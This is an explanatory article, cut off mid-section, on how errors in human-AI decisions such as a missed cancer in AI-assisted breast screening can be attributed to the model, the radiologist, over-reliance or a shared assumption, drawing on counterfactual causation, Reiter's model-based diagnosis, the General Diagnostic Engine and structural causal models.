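# Attributing errors in human-AI decision-making to the model, the human or a shared assumption

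## What it means to blame one part of a human-AI decision

A human-AI loop is a decision process in which a person and an AI system each act on what the other produces. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots. An engineer accepts or rejects code that a model wrote, and the model then builds on what the engineer kept. When the two reach a wrong conclusion, people can seldom tell from the outcome alone where the error came from.

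An error in a human-AI decision may come from the model, the person, the way the person used the model, or a *shared assumption*. The person may have used the model badly, say by accepting its answer without checking, even though both performed about as well as expected. A shared assumption is a premise that both the person and the model rely on, so both go wrong if it is false. More than one of these can be at fault at once. Sometimes none of them is and the case was too hard, which is common in cancer screening.

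### Cause, fault and blame

"Whose fault was it?" combines three questions that need different evidence. Something is a *cause* if the error would not have happened without it, under stated conditions. A *fault* is a departure from how a part was supposed to work. *Blame* is a judgment that someone should have acted differently, given what they knew and could do.

A part can be a cause without being at fault. If a maker promises that its software finds nine cancers in ten, the software will be a cause of some missed cancers even when it works as promised. A fault can also make no difference to the result. A radiologist who skips half of a woman's images has broken the rules, but if the tumour shows on none of the images, the woman would have received the same result anyway. Anglo-American law makes a similar separation, at least in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's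 *Causation in the Law*, the conventional test is whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's act, with a further requirement of "proximate" cause. Lawyers still dispute whether that requirement concerns facts or policy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) notes that philosophers almost always use "blame" to mean a response to a moral agent, setting aside the causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. Some think this response is a judgment, while others think it is an emotion such as resentment. An accomplice can judge that a crime was wrong and still admire it, which suggests that judgment alone is not enough for blame. The disagreement matters little for tracing errors, because the judgment is the part that evidence can support or undermine.

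Whether a model can be blamed at all is also disputed. Babushkina, in *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis* (2022), argues that an AI system cannot make a mistake if it is a tool. A tool can produce an error, which is a gap between the result and the truth, but a mistake requires someone who was aiming at the truth and was free to go about it differently. A blood-pressure monitor with a low battery, for example, produces errors but does not make mistakes. Someone who accepts this argument can still call a model faulty, because a fault only requires failing to meet a standard. But any blame then has to fall on the people who built, bought or relied on the model, and it may fall on nobody.

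Survey participants also distinguish between causing an outcome and being to blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), they rated the AI as more of a cause than the human (73 against 60 on average) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). These averages pool three conditions, and the ratings varied considerably between them.

### One missed cancer, four explanations

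An AI program and a radiologist each read a woman's breast screening scan, and the clinic recalls her for more tests if either flags it. The radiologist can open the program's result on the same screen. Both readings come out "clear", but she has cancer.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested something close to this arrangement in Germany. Two radiologists and the program Transpara separately read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 15,356 women, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a consensus meeting. This process found 115 cancers. The study could not count a cancer like the one in the story, because a woman whom neither the radiologists nor the program flagged had no further tests and was recorded as negative. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* shows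 that such cancers exist. It reports 18 confirmed cancers that screening had missed in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, and the AI had failed to locate 15 of them.

Suppose the model's training left it poor at detecting this kind of tumour, and the radiologist reads with care but sees nothing that a careful reader would act on. The model then had the better chance of catching the tumour, and its weakness explains the miss. Transpara missed 13 of the 115 German cancers, including 4 of the 12 that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. An average radiologist would have missed about 2 of those 12, but with so few cases the difference is only a hint of a weakness. Other programs may have different weaknesses. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, found that the cancers a different program missed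 were smaller than those that radiologists missed (a median of 9 mm against 21 mm, in just 26 cases), whereas Transpara beat the average radiologist on small tumours.

In another case, a tired radiologist overlooks a visible mass, and the program misses it too, as one of its ordinary errors. Tiredness is easy to blame afterwards, but the claim needs evidence. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Over 200 women's mammograms read without a break, cancer detection did not fall and false alarms decreased. These experts chose their own breaks, so the result does not cover a radiologist who has no choice, or one who has not slept. If the clinic's roster left no room for sleep, blame may belong to whoever drew it up. AuntMinnie's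 *Study reveals radiology's hidden safety risks* quotes a Massachusetts team as saying that safety events in radiology often come from flaws in the system rather than one person's mistake.

In another version, the radiologist has a doubt but drops it after seeing the AI's "clear". This is *over-reliance*, following AI advice that is wrong. (*Under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right.) The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions clearly pulled radiologists towards the AI's answer, but the figures probably do not carry over to a clinic, because the product was not real and the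 first ten suggestions were all correct.

In the last case, the scan belongs to another patient, who is healthy. Both readers interpret the image correctly but misdiagnose the woman because they assumed it was hers. Estimates of how often such mix-ups happen vary a lot. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a hospital where staff misfiled 0.075% of X-rays. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* reports at least 67 wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million examinations at another institution. That rate is about twenty times lower, but it is a lower bound, and such errors can easily go unnoticed.

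In all four versions, the clinic's file has the same entries: AI clear, radiologist clear, no recall, and later a diagnosis of cancer. A somewhat fuller file might not distinguish them either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some did so because it pointed out a finding they had overlooked and others because they trusted it over their own judgment, but the changed rating looks the same in both cases.

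### The counterfactual test

The *counterfactual test* is to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the error still occurs. Hume stated the idea in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory on it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes Lewis as saying that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it".

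Holding the rest fixed means keeping the past as it was until just before the change. If the radiologist had flagged the scan, the tumour would have been just as faint and the AI would still have returned "clear". Lewis ruled out what he called backtracking, which here would mean inferring that the tumour must have been plainer and that the AI would therefore have flagged it as well.

The test gives the same result for the two verdicts in every version. A flag from either reader would have brought the woman back, so each "clear" is always a cause. This is true even with the wrong scan, where a flag would have been a lucky error. Lawyers call these concurrent causes, meaning that each is necessary but they are sufficient only together. Courts commonly hold each party fully liable, according to the encyclopedia's entry on law. Some causal models instead assign each cause a degree of responsibility.

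The informative changes are earlier ones, such as giving the scan to a rested radiologist, hiding the AI's result, using a model trained on more tumours of this kind, or displaying the right woman's scan. Even these changes do not each correspond to a single version of the case. A better model would also have caught the mass that the tired radiologist missed, so the model's limits are a cause in that version too, but they are not a fault if the program performed to its specification. One can find causes with this test, but finding a fault also requires a standard for each part. Formal methods of diagnosis start from such standards.

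"Would" is also often too strong. In the German study, the average radiologist reading alone found about 76% of the 115 cancers, so a rested replacement would have improved the woman's chances but could still have missed her cancer. Lewis allowed for this by counting something as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it.

Blame is harder to assign when a backup cause would have produced the same error. Suppose that the radiologist deferred to the AI but was also too tired to have spotted the mass without it. The error would have happened even without the deference, yet the deference is what caused it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Lewis's first answer was to trace the chain of steps that actually led from cause to effect, but later critics found cases that defeat any simple version of the theory. An investigator who changes one part and sees the same error should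 therefore check for a backup cause before ruling out that part as the cause.

### Evidence that separates the versions

Nobody can rerun the day of the screening, but a clinic can rerun parts of it if it kept the right records. These are the results one would expect if each version were true:

| What happened | Radiologist's reading before seeing the AI's | Other radiologists, same scan | AI, run on the woman's own scan |
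|---|---|---|---|
| Model weak on this tumour | Clear | Mostly clear | Clear |
| Radiologist tired | Clear | Mostly flag | Clear |
| Radiologist deferred | Flag, or a noted doubt | Mostly flag | Clear |
| Another patient's scan | Clear | Clear | Probably flag |

The radiologist's own first reading is the record clinics can most easily lose. The German study preserved it by hiding the AI's result until the radiologists had finished. Where readers see each other's work from the start, only a comparison over many cases can help attribute errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings from either an AI or a colleague, for a total of 1,760 double readings. Final decisions were right less often after an AI's reading (80.8% against 85.0%). But after adjusting for whether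 the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI's. The AI's false alarms therefore explain the drop, and the radiologists' handling of them made up for part of it. However, some AI errors may just be easier to spot. Radiologists overturned 29 of 46 wrong marks on harmless coarse calcium deposits but only 9 of 42 on benign masses.

The inputs come next, meaning the image itself and the name attached to it. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) calls a premise load-bearing when a pending decision depends on it, and proposes that systems show experts what would change if it flipped. If "this is her scan" flips, both readings become worthless at once. Two "clear" results look like two pieces of evidence, and a person who counts them that way when they overlap can end up worse off than with one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*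 (2026) gives the expected loss of such a person as

$$\frac{S + 2\lambda a}{S^2}, \qquad S = p + h + a,$$

where *p* is the precision of the person's prior knowledge, *h* that of the person's own evidence and *a* that of the AI's, and λ measures the overlap. Set every precision to 1. With no overlap the loss is 1/3; with λ = 1 it is 5/9, which is worse than the 1/2 that the AI would manage alone.

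Errors can also come from the instructions people give the program. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the German clinics treated only a 10 as a flag. Seven of the invasive cancers it "missed" had scored 9. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that a different rule, which let in some 9s and dropped some weak 10s, would have raised the number of cancers flagged from 102 to 107 of the 115. They worked this out afterwards on the same data, so the new rule may look better than it is, but the program missed those five cancers because of the cut-off people had chosen.

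The true outcome is known last, sometimes two years later, and it can mislead. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed 46 cancers found after a clear screening. They judged that 41% had shown nothing to justify a recall and only 17% were obvious misses. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found no visible abnormality in 68.9% of 119 such cases. A cancer with no visible abnormality produces the same row of the table as a weak model, and distinguishing them requires the program's record on many similar tumours. Moshina's reviewers also knew where each cancer was. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, such knowledge makes a finding look more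 obvious than it was, so 17% is, if anything, too high an estimate of the share for which anyone deserved blame.

### Different repairs

A weak model needs retraining on more tumours of the kind it misses. A tired radiologist needs rest, or training if the problem is skill. But forced breaks might mainly produce false alarms, because in the English data experts recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th, with no loss of detection. If the radiologist deferred to the AI, the interface needs to change, for example by hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has committed to a reading. If the scan was of the wrong patient, the remedy is an identity check. One hospital began photographing patients along with their portable X-rays, and its staff noticed a wrong-patient error within the first 350.

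The wrong repair can do harm as well as waste money. Suppose the clinic blames the model for the mixed-up scan and sends the scan back to the developer as an example of a missed cancer. The model would then learn to flag healthy women, because the image shows a healthy breast.

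## The General Diagnostic Engine and diagnosis by logic

Model-based diagnosis is a way of finding the faulty parts of a system by comparing what the system did with what it would have done if every part had worked. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s, mostly for electronic circuits. An investigator has to know what each part is supposed to do and how the parts connect, but needs no record of earlier failures. The result is a list of *diagnoses*, each a set of parts whose failure would explain the observations.

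Older diagnostic programs worked from experts' rules of thumb. *Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) gives the example of a car that will not start. A mechanic's rule might be that if the lights come on, the battery is not flat. This rule works for a car with one battery but not for a car with two, and nothing in it shows that it depends on the wiring. Reasoning from a description of the wiring gives the right answer for both cars, and also works for a car so new that nobody has seen one break down.

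### Reiter's theory

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gave the method its standard logical form. The investigator supplies a *system description*, a list of *components* and a set of *observations*. The system description is a set of logical sentences that state how the components connect and how each one behaves when it is normal. For example, the sentence for an adder would be "if this adder is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs", which doesn't specify what a broken adder does.

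A diagnostic problem exists when the observations contradict the description together with the assumption that every component is normal. The investigator then withdraws that assumption for some of the components until the contradiction disappears. Withdrawing it for all of them would usually work, but would be useless as a diagnosis. Reiter therefore added a principle of parsimony, under which a diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that

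$$\text{description} \;\cup\; \text{observations} \;\cup\; \{\, c \text{ is normal} : c \notin \Delta \,\}$$

is consistent. "Minimal" means that no component can be dropped from the set. It does not mean that the set is the smallest available, so a diagnosis with two components can stand beside a diagnosis with one.

Trying every possible set of components would take too long in a large system, so Reiter found a faster method that uses *conflict sets*. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be normal, given the observations. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. A diagnosis must include a member of every conflict set because at least one component in each is faulty. Conversely, if a set includes a member of every conflict set, the components outside it contain no complete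 conflict set, so the investigator can consistently assume that they all work.

### Three multipliers and two adders

Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams turned the same ideas into a program called the General Diagnostic Engine. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) explains the program with a small circuit that has since become the standard teaching example. The circuit's inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

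| Component | What it computes | Value if everything works |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

An engineer measures the two outputs and finds F = 10 and G = 12. F should be 12 if M1, M2 and A1 are all working, so at least one of them is faulty, and {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set.

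The engine also reasons backwards through the circuit, and this reveals another conflict, although G has its expected value. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 works too, Y must be 4, because F is 10. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict set.

A1 and M1 belong to both conflict sets, so each is a diagnosis by itself. A1 may be adding wrongly, or M1 may be outputting 4 instead of 6. M2 belongs only to the conflict over F. If M2 were the only broken part, Y would be 4 and G would be 10, which is 2 too low. A fault in M2 therefore requires a second fault that makes up the difference, either in A2 (adding 2 too many) or in M3 (outputting 8). The four minimal diagnoses are {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}.

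Five components can be faulty in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The two measurements eliminate only five of these, because any larger set that contains one of the four diagnoses also remains possible. The correct value of G does not rule out a fault in any component, because two faults can cancel out. De Kleer and Williams therefore draw no conclusion when two predictions of the same value agree. Similarly, agreement between a person and a model does not prove that either is free of error.

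De Kleer and Williams also connect their method to David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. They cite Ginsberg, who treats each component's failure as a counterfactual supposition. The minimal diagnoses then correspond to the possible worlds most similar to the one in which the circuit works.

### Ranking the diagnoses and choosing what to measure

To choose among the diagnoses, the engine needs one more input, the probability that each component fails. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, so the starting probability of a set is a product:

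$$p(\Delta) = \prod_{c \in \Delta} p_c \prod_{c \notin \Delta} (1 - p_c).$$

If each of the five components fails 1% of the time, the chance that nothing is wrong is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. A fault in one component alone is 99 times as likely as faults in that component and one particular other. The engine updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each measurement. The probability of a diagnosis rises if it predicted the measured value and drops to zero if it predicted a different one. If a diagnosis predicts no value, the engine treats every possible value as equally likely.

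The next question is where to put the probe. De Kleer and Williams use entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when many diagnoses are about equally likely and close to zero when one dominates. For each possible measurement the engine calculates the entropy it expects to be left with afterwards, and it picks the measurement that leaves the least. After some algebra, this amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} p(x = v_k)\,\ln p(x = v_k) \;+\; p(U)\ln m \;+\; 1,$$

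where *x* is the quantity to measure, *v*₁ to *v*ₘ are its possible values and *p*(*U*) is the total probability of the diagnoses that make no prediction about it. A score of 1 means that the measurement would reveal nothing. A measurement does well if the leading diagnoses disagree about its result and split the probability evenly. The engine looks only one step ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of measurements takes too much computation. Rodler (2020), in *DynamicHS*, notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

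De Kleer and Williams tested the rule on a deliberately difficult hypothetical fault in which M2's output was 2 too low and A2 added 2 too much, so the errors cancelled in G.

| After measuring | Leading diagnoses | Best next measurement (score) |
|---|---|---|
| F = 10 | {A1}, {M1}, {M2}: 32.3% each | G (0.28) |
| G = 12 | {A1}, {M1}: 47.8% each | X (0.28) |
| X = 6 | {A1}: 94.2% | Y (0.90) |
| Y = 4 | M2 certainly faulty, with at least one other | Z (0.14) |
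| Z = 6 | {M2, A2}: 97.0% | None left |

After the third measurement, the engine gave a 94.2% probability to the diagnosis that A1 was faulty, although A1 was working, and about 1% to the true diagnosis. De Kleer and Williams suggest that an engineer might stop once a diagnosis gets near a threshold, such as 90%, and should set the threshold higher where a misdiagnosis would do more harm. An engineer who had stopped at 90% here would have replaced a good adder and left two broken parts in the circuit. The engine's calculation was correct, because double faults are rare, but this circuit happened to have one.

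### The missed cancer as a circuit

Besides physical objects, De Kleer and Williams count processes and even steps in a logical inference as components that can fail, and they mention a mistaken scientific hypothesis as an example. A shared assumption can therefore be listed as a component of its own.

For the missed cancer, let S be the premise that the scan belongs to the woman, M the model's ability to flag her cancer and H the radiologist's ability to do so. The description needs two sentences:

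- If S and M are in order and the woman has cancer, the AI flags the scan.
- If S and H are in order and the woman has cancer, the radiologist flags the scan.

The observations are that she has cancer and that the AI and the radiologist both read the scan as "clear". The AI's reading contradicts the assumption that S and M are both in order, so {S, M} is a conflict set. The radiologist's reading makes {S, H} a conflict set in the same way. The minimal hitting sets of these two are {S} and {M, H}, which means that either the scan was the wrong one or both readers missed the cancer. A failure of M alone is not a diagnosis, because it doesn't explain the radiologist's "clear".

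Suppose that the model and the radiologist each miss 10% of cancers, independently of each other, that 1% of scans belong to the wrong patient, and that a wrong scan always reads "clear". For a woman with cancer, the chance of two "clear" readings is 0.01 from wrong scans plus 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099 from double misses. So

$$P(\text{S at fault}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0099} = \frac{0.01}{0.0199} \approx 50\%.$$

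A mix-up is ten times rarer than a miss by either reader, but a single mix-up explains both verdicts, whereas without one both readers must have missed. An investigator who started with the most frequent kind of failure would suspect the readers first and would be wrong half the time.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much information, in bits, each possible next step would provide. One bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. The second row assumes that another radiologist would also independently miss 10% of cancers.

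| Next step | Result if the scan was wrong | Result if both readers missed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the patient label | Mismatch | Match | 1.00 bit |
| Show the same image to another radiologist | Clear | Flag, 90% of the time | 0.76 bits |
| Run the AI again on the same image | Clear | Clear | 0 bits |

Checking the label is the best step because its two possible results are almost equally likely and either one would leave no doubt. If another radiologist also reads the image as "clear", it is probably the wrong scan, but it might still show a cancer that a third reader has missed. Running the AI on the woman's own scan would help too, but staff would have to find that scan first, and finding it would already settle the question.

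The 50% depends on the numbers used to calculate it. At the hospital where staff misfiled 0.075% of X-rays, S's share would be about 7%. The assumption of independence matters as much. A faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, and in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, even separately written programs failed together more often than independence predicts. If both readers missed the same 5% of cancers, S's share would fall to 17%. De Kleer and Williams say that their method could handle dependent faults but would need a great deal of data.

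This description leaves out over-reliance because it makes the radiologist's verdict depend only on the image. An investigator can include it by adding a component, U, for the radiologist's use of the AI. The radiologist's verdict follows from their own reading when U works, and copies the AI's when U fails. The conflict sets become {S, M} and {S, H, U}, and the diagnoses become {S}, {M, H} and {M, U}. If radiologists copy the AI in a fifth of cases, a wrong scan accounts for 27% of the double "clears", independent misses for 21%, and copying a wrong verdict for 52%.

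The best next step also changes, because the radiologist's own reading from before the AI's result appeared is now worth 1.00 bit on the engine's measure, against 0.83 for the label. That reading can show both that the radiologist copied and whether the radiologist had seen the tumour. In a clinic where deference is common, the missing record of a first reading may therefore be the most useful evidence.

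### Plans and teams

When people and machines carry out a plan together, an investigator can treat each action as a component. *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* (de Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2008) does this for a suitcase that fails to arrive in Amsterdam from New York. Its *primary diagnosis* identifies the action that failed. Eight actions took the suitcase from check-in to the arrivals belt, and the failure of any one would explain the loss. If other passengers' bags from the same flight arrived, loading, flying and unloading presumably worked, and only three actions remain: labelling the suitcase, moving it to the sorting hall and sorting it.

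*Secondary diagnosis* is the search for why the action failed, whether because of the equipment, the people or the surroundings. The repair depends on it. Suppose the suitcase bound for Amsterdam (AMS) turns up in Amman (AMM). The sorting machine's sensor may be reading S as M, the check-in agent may have made an error, or the label may be damaged. These causes lead to different predictions. A bad sensor will go on misrouting bags to other airports whose codes differ in the same way, while a damaged label affects one suitcase. In the missed cancer case, the primary diagnosis might be that the radiologist's reading failed, and the secondary diagnosis could be lack of sleep, a confusing screen or the AI's wrong answer.

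De Jonge and colleagues treat responsibility as another separate matter, using a table that assigns each kind of failure to someone. A pilot is responsible for a rough landing, for example, and the maintenance staff for a tyre that bursts during one. The table is an input to the method, so somebody has to decide beforehand who is responsible for what, and diagnosis can't show whether that decision was fair. The maintenance agent may be responsible for a faulty sensor, or the airport authority may be responsible for cutting the maintenance budget. De Jonge and colleagues leave such layers of responsibility to future work.

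An investigator does not always know what each team member was trying to do. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied software helicopter pilots in a battlefield simulation. Two attackers and a scout were supposed to fly to a way-point, where the attackers would land and the scout would go ahead to find the enemy. In one run a sensor failed, and one attacker flew on past the way-point with the scout. None of the pilot programs detected the problem, although people watching the screen quickly saw that something was wrong.

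Kaminka and Tambe's remedy was to have the agents watch one another and compare beliefs, in a sense of "belief" that a program can work out from behaviour. An attacker that has just landed must be treating the way-point as reached, because reaching it is the condition for landing. An attacker that is still flying in formation must be treating it as not yet reached. Members of a team are supposed to agree on this, so the pair

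$$\{\text{way-point reached},\ \text{way-point not reached}\}$$

is the diagnosis. It shows what the two agents disagree about without showing which of them is right. The attacker with the broken sensor can then adopt its teammate's belief or negotiate.

Kaminka and Tambe went through all eight combinations of pilots missing the way-point, six of which leave the team in disagreement. A scout watching the others detected all six. An attacker detected only four, because the scout flies forward whether or not it has registered the way-point, and the attacker's program assumed agreement whenever a teammate's behavior was consistent with it. They proved that this assumption never raises a false alarm but can miss failures. Assuming disagreement whenever the behavior allows it catches every failure but raises false alarms. Detecting a disagreement was also easier than explaining it. In another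 scenario, where the scout's message to the attackers got lost, the scout correctly detected a disagreement but wrongly concluded that the waiting attackers were obeying an order to halt.

These programs had their plans written out in advance. The Who&When benchmark sets a similar problem for teams of language-model agents, using records of their actions.

### Parts that have no specification

The main objection to using any of this on a human-AI loop is that there is no definition of correct output for a radiologist, as there is for an adder. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, start from the idea that knowing how something was supposed to work helps explain why it stopped working. But nobody can write down the correct output of a radiologist or a neural network for every possible image. De Jonge and colleagues note the same difficulty with agents' beliefs,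 which they say cannot generally be listed in advance as normal or faulty because that may depend on the context.

Some human work does come with a specification. In *Unexpected Situations Diagnosis*, Berdjag, Vanderhaegen and colleagues used the guidelines that drivers learn in training to model how a tram driver leaves a stop. The driver waits for passengers, selects the side for the doors, presses the button to close them and accelerates slowly. Sensors register each hand's movements and the tram's speed, and a program checks whether the sequence of signals fits the guidelines. The first version wrongly accepted a sequence in which the driver operated the doors after starting to accelerate. A stricter version put that sequence on hold as suspicious.

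Good drivers also depart from the guidelines when something unexpected happens, which is harder to handle. Berdjag and colleagues therefore gave the program a state for reactions. If the driver does something unplanned after observing the result of an action, the program reports an unexpected situation and does not yet count an error. They worked through one simplified example of a tram leaving a stop, a task that follows a more fixed procedure than most skilled work, and did not measure how often the program would be right with real drivers. They also warn that people are unpredictable enough for automated diagnosis to produce an unacceptable number of false alarms.

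Where there is no procedure, a statistical norm can take its place. One of Reiter's examples is that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute. This norm can be expressed in the logic, and a pulse of 150 contradicts it, but so does the slow pulse of a healthy endurance athlete. With such a norm, "abnormal" means "unusual", and someone still has to judge whether something unusual is a fault.

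Norms for accuracy raise a further difficulty because they concern rates. If a program is supposed to find nine cancers in ten, one missed cancer is consistent with that norm, and only a run of cases can contradict it. In the German screening study, the program Transpara missed 4 of 12 triple-negative cancers. A program that missed 10% of every type would miss at least 4 of 12 about 2.6% of the time, so the result is some evidence of a weakness. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because anyone who checks enough types of cancer will find one with a bad result by chance.

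The diagnosis {M, H} therefore means only that both readers missed this cancer. An adder that gives a wrong sum is faulty, but a reader can cause a wrong result by missing a cancer without being at fault. The logic is still valid despite the objection, but it can only narrow down which parts led to the wrong result. Other evidence is needed to determine whether those parts were at fault.

*Fault models*, which describe how a part behaves when it is broken, help more. Rodler distinguishes weak descriptions, which cover only normal behaviour, from strong ones, which also cover faulty behaviour. Reiter gives the example of a resistor that, when faulty, is normally either open or shorted. A person can know how something tends to fail without being able to say what it should do in every case. The missed-cancer example already used a fault model, because it assumed that a wrong scan always reads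 "clear". If each reading of a wrong scan had been a coin toss, S's share would have been 20% instead of 50%.

Treating a list of known failures as complete can lead a diagnostic program to rule out a faulty component. SOPHIE, an earlier program that de Kleer and Williams discuss, had an exhaustive list of the ways each component could fail. If none of them matched the symptoms, SOPHIE treated the component as working. This shortcut is useful only if the list really is exhaustive. Hamscher and Davis count it among the field's unsolved problems that a program cannot diagnose a component that fails in a way the program does not hypothesise. The list of failures for resistors is short and long established, but nobody can call any such list complete for a neural network released a few months ago.

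### Premises outside the list of components

If the investigator of the missed cancer never thinks of a mix-up, the description has no S in it. Its sentences become "if M is in order and the woman has cancer, the AI flags the scan", and the same for H. The conflict sets shrink to {M} and {H}, and the only diagnosis is {M, H}, with a probability of 100%. On the numbers used above, the scan was the wrong one in half of such cases. In 41% of all such cases, neither reader would have missed the cancer on the right image, but the investigator would still conclude, by valid logic, that both had failed.

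In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis is a subset of the listed components, and everything in the system description is assumed true. Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* makes this clear by restating the theory as a method of belief revision. When an observation contradicts the current beliefs, the method retracts only the "assumables", which are the statements that particular components are working, and keeps every sentence of the description. A false premise in the description can therefore be the sole cause of an error without appearing in any diagnosis.

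Bregon's *Consistency-Based Diagnosis* lists several premises that every application shares, including that the system's intended function is known, that its design achieves that function and that all malfunctions come from faulty components. Struss writes the premise about design as a formula in which the model of the working system entails the system's goals. The cut-off that the German clinics chose shows how this premise can fail. The program produced its scores and the clinics applied their rule, both as designed, but the cut-off still turned some high scores into misses. Anyone using a description that took the cut-off for granted would have blamed the program.

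An investigator does get a warning that the description is wrong, but only after someone has cleared every listed suspect, and most investigations stop at the first plausible one. Reiter showed that a diagnosis exists only if the observations are consistent with the description. Suppose staff test the AI and the radiologist on the woman's own scan and both flag it immediately. If the investigator then records M and H as working, no diagnosis is left because the list has no other suspects, so the description must be wrong. De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting, where the description is presumed right and the device broken, from theory formation, where the reverse is presumed.

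The remedy is to move premises out of the description and onto the list of components that may be faulty. Programs that debug collections of logical rules do this routinely. In the version of the theory that Rodler uses, each rule is a component, and a separate set holds only the background knowledge the investigator trusts. The rules "if A then B" and "if A then not B" together imply that A is false. If the investigator knows that this should not follow, at least one of the rules must be faulty. A clinic's premises about labels, cut-offs and image files could be treated the same way. Each added premise doubles the number of possible combinations, which makes the search longer, and someone still has to think of a premise before it can be listed.

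Comparing beliefs does not solve this problem. Of the eight combinations that Kaminka and Tambe examined, two show no disagreement. In one, all three pilots register the way-point and the mission goes as planned. In the other, all three fail to register it and fly on together. The monitoring program reports agreement in both cases. Similarly, in their scout scenario, if the scout never identifies the enemy, the attackers wait indefinitely for its message and all three agents keep to the same plan. Kaminka and Tambe accurately count these as failures of the task and not of teamwork, but this means that their method cannot find them.

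The AI and the radiologist who both took the scan to be the woman's were in the same position as those three pilots. A system that compared their premises would have found no disagreement. The later diagnosis of cancer, a fact from outside the loop, exposed the error, but only because the investigator had a description that the diagnosis could contradict.

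## Causal models that assign degrees of responsibility

A minimal diagnosis identifies parts whose failure would explain an error, but not how much each part contributed. Structural causal models can quantify each part's contribution, usually as a number between 0 and 1, and researchers have applied them to people who work with AI. The numbers depend heavily on how the investigator describes the decision, and two reasonable methods can give completely different results for the same error, such as a missed cancer.

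### Structural equations and actual causes

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire as an example. Lightning (L), a dropped match (D) and the fire (F) are each 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. If either source is enough to start the fire, F = max(L, D). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, F = min(L, D). The equations run in one direction, so dropping a match can cause a fire, but a fire doesn't cause anyone to drop a match. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the investigator replaces its equation with a fixed value, leaves the other equations alone and solves the model again.

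The missed cancer has the same form. Let M be 1 if the AI flags the scan, H be 1 if the radiologist does, and R be 1 if the clinic recalls the woman. The clinic recalls her if either flags the scan, so R = max(M, H). A clinic that wanted fewer false alarms might require both flags, and then R = min(M, H).

The counterfactual test gives an odd result under the stricter rule. If both readings are "clear" and only one changes to a flag, the woman still gets no recall, so neither reading counts as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* avoids this by letting the investigator change other things first. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use in *Responsibility and Blame*, an event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

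1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some setting of other variables, called a *contingency*, changing X prevents the outcome. With X unchanged, the outcome still happens under that contingency, even if any of the steps between X and the outcome return to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous.

The second half of condition 2 deals with backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a cause under the simple test. Under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, which makes it a cause. The same argument fails for Billy because his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and his rock still doesn't hit, the bottle stays intact even though he throws.

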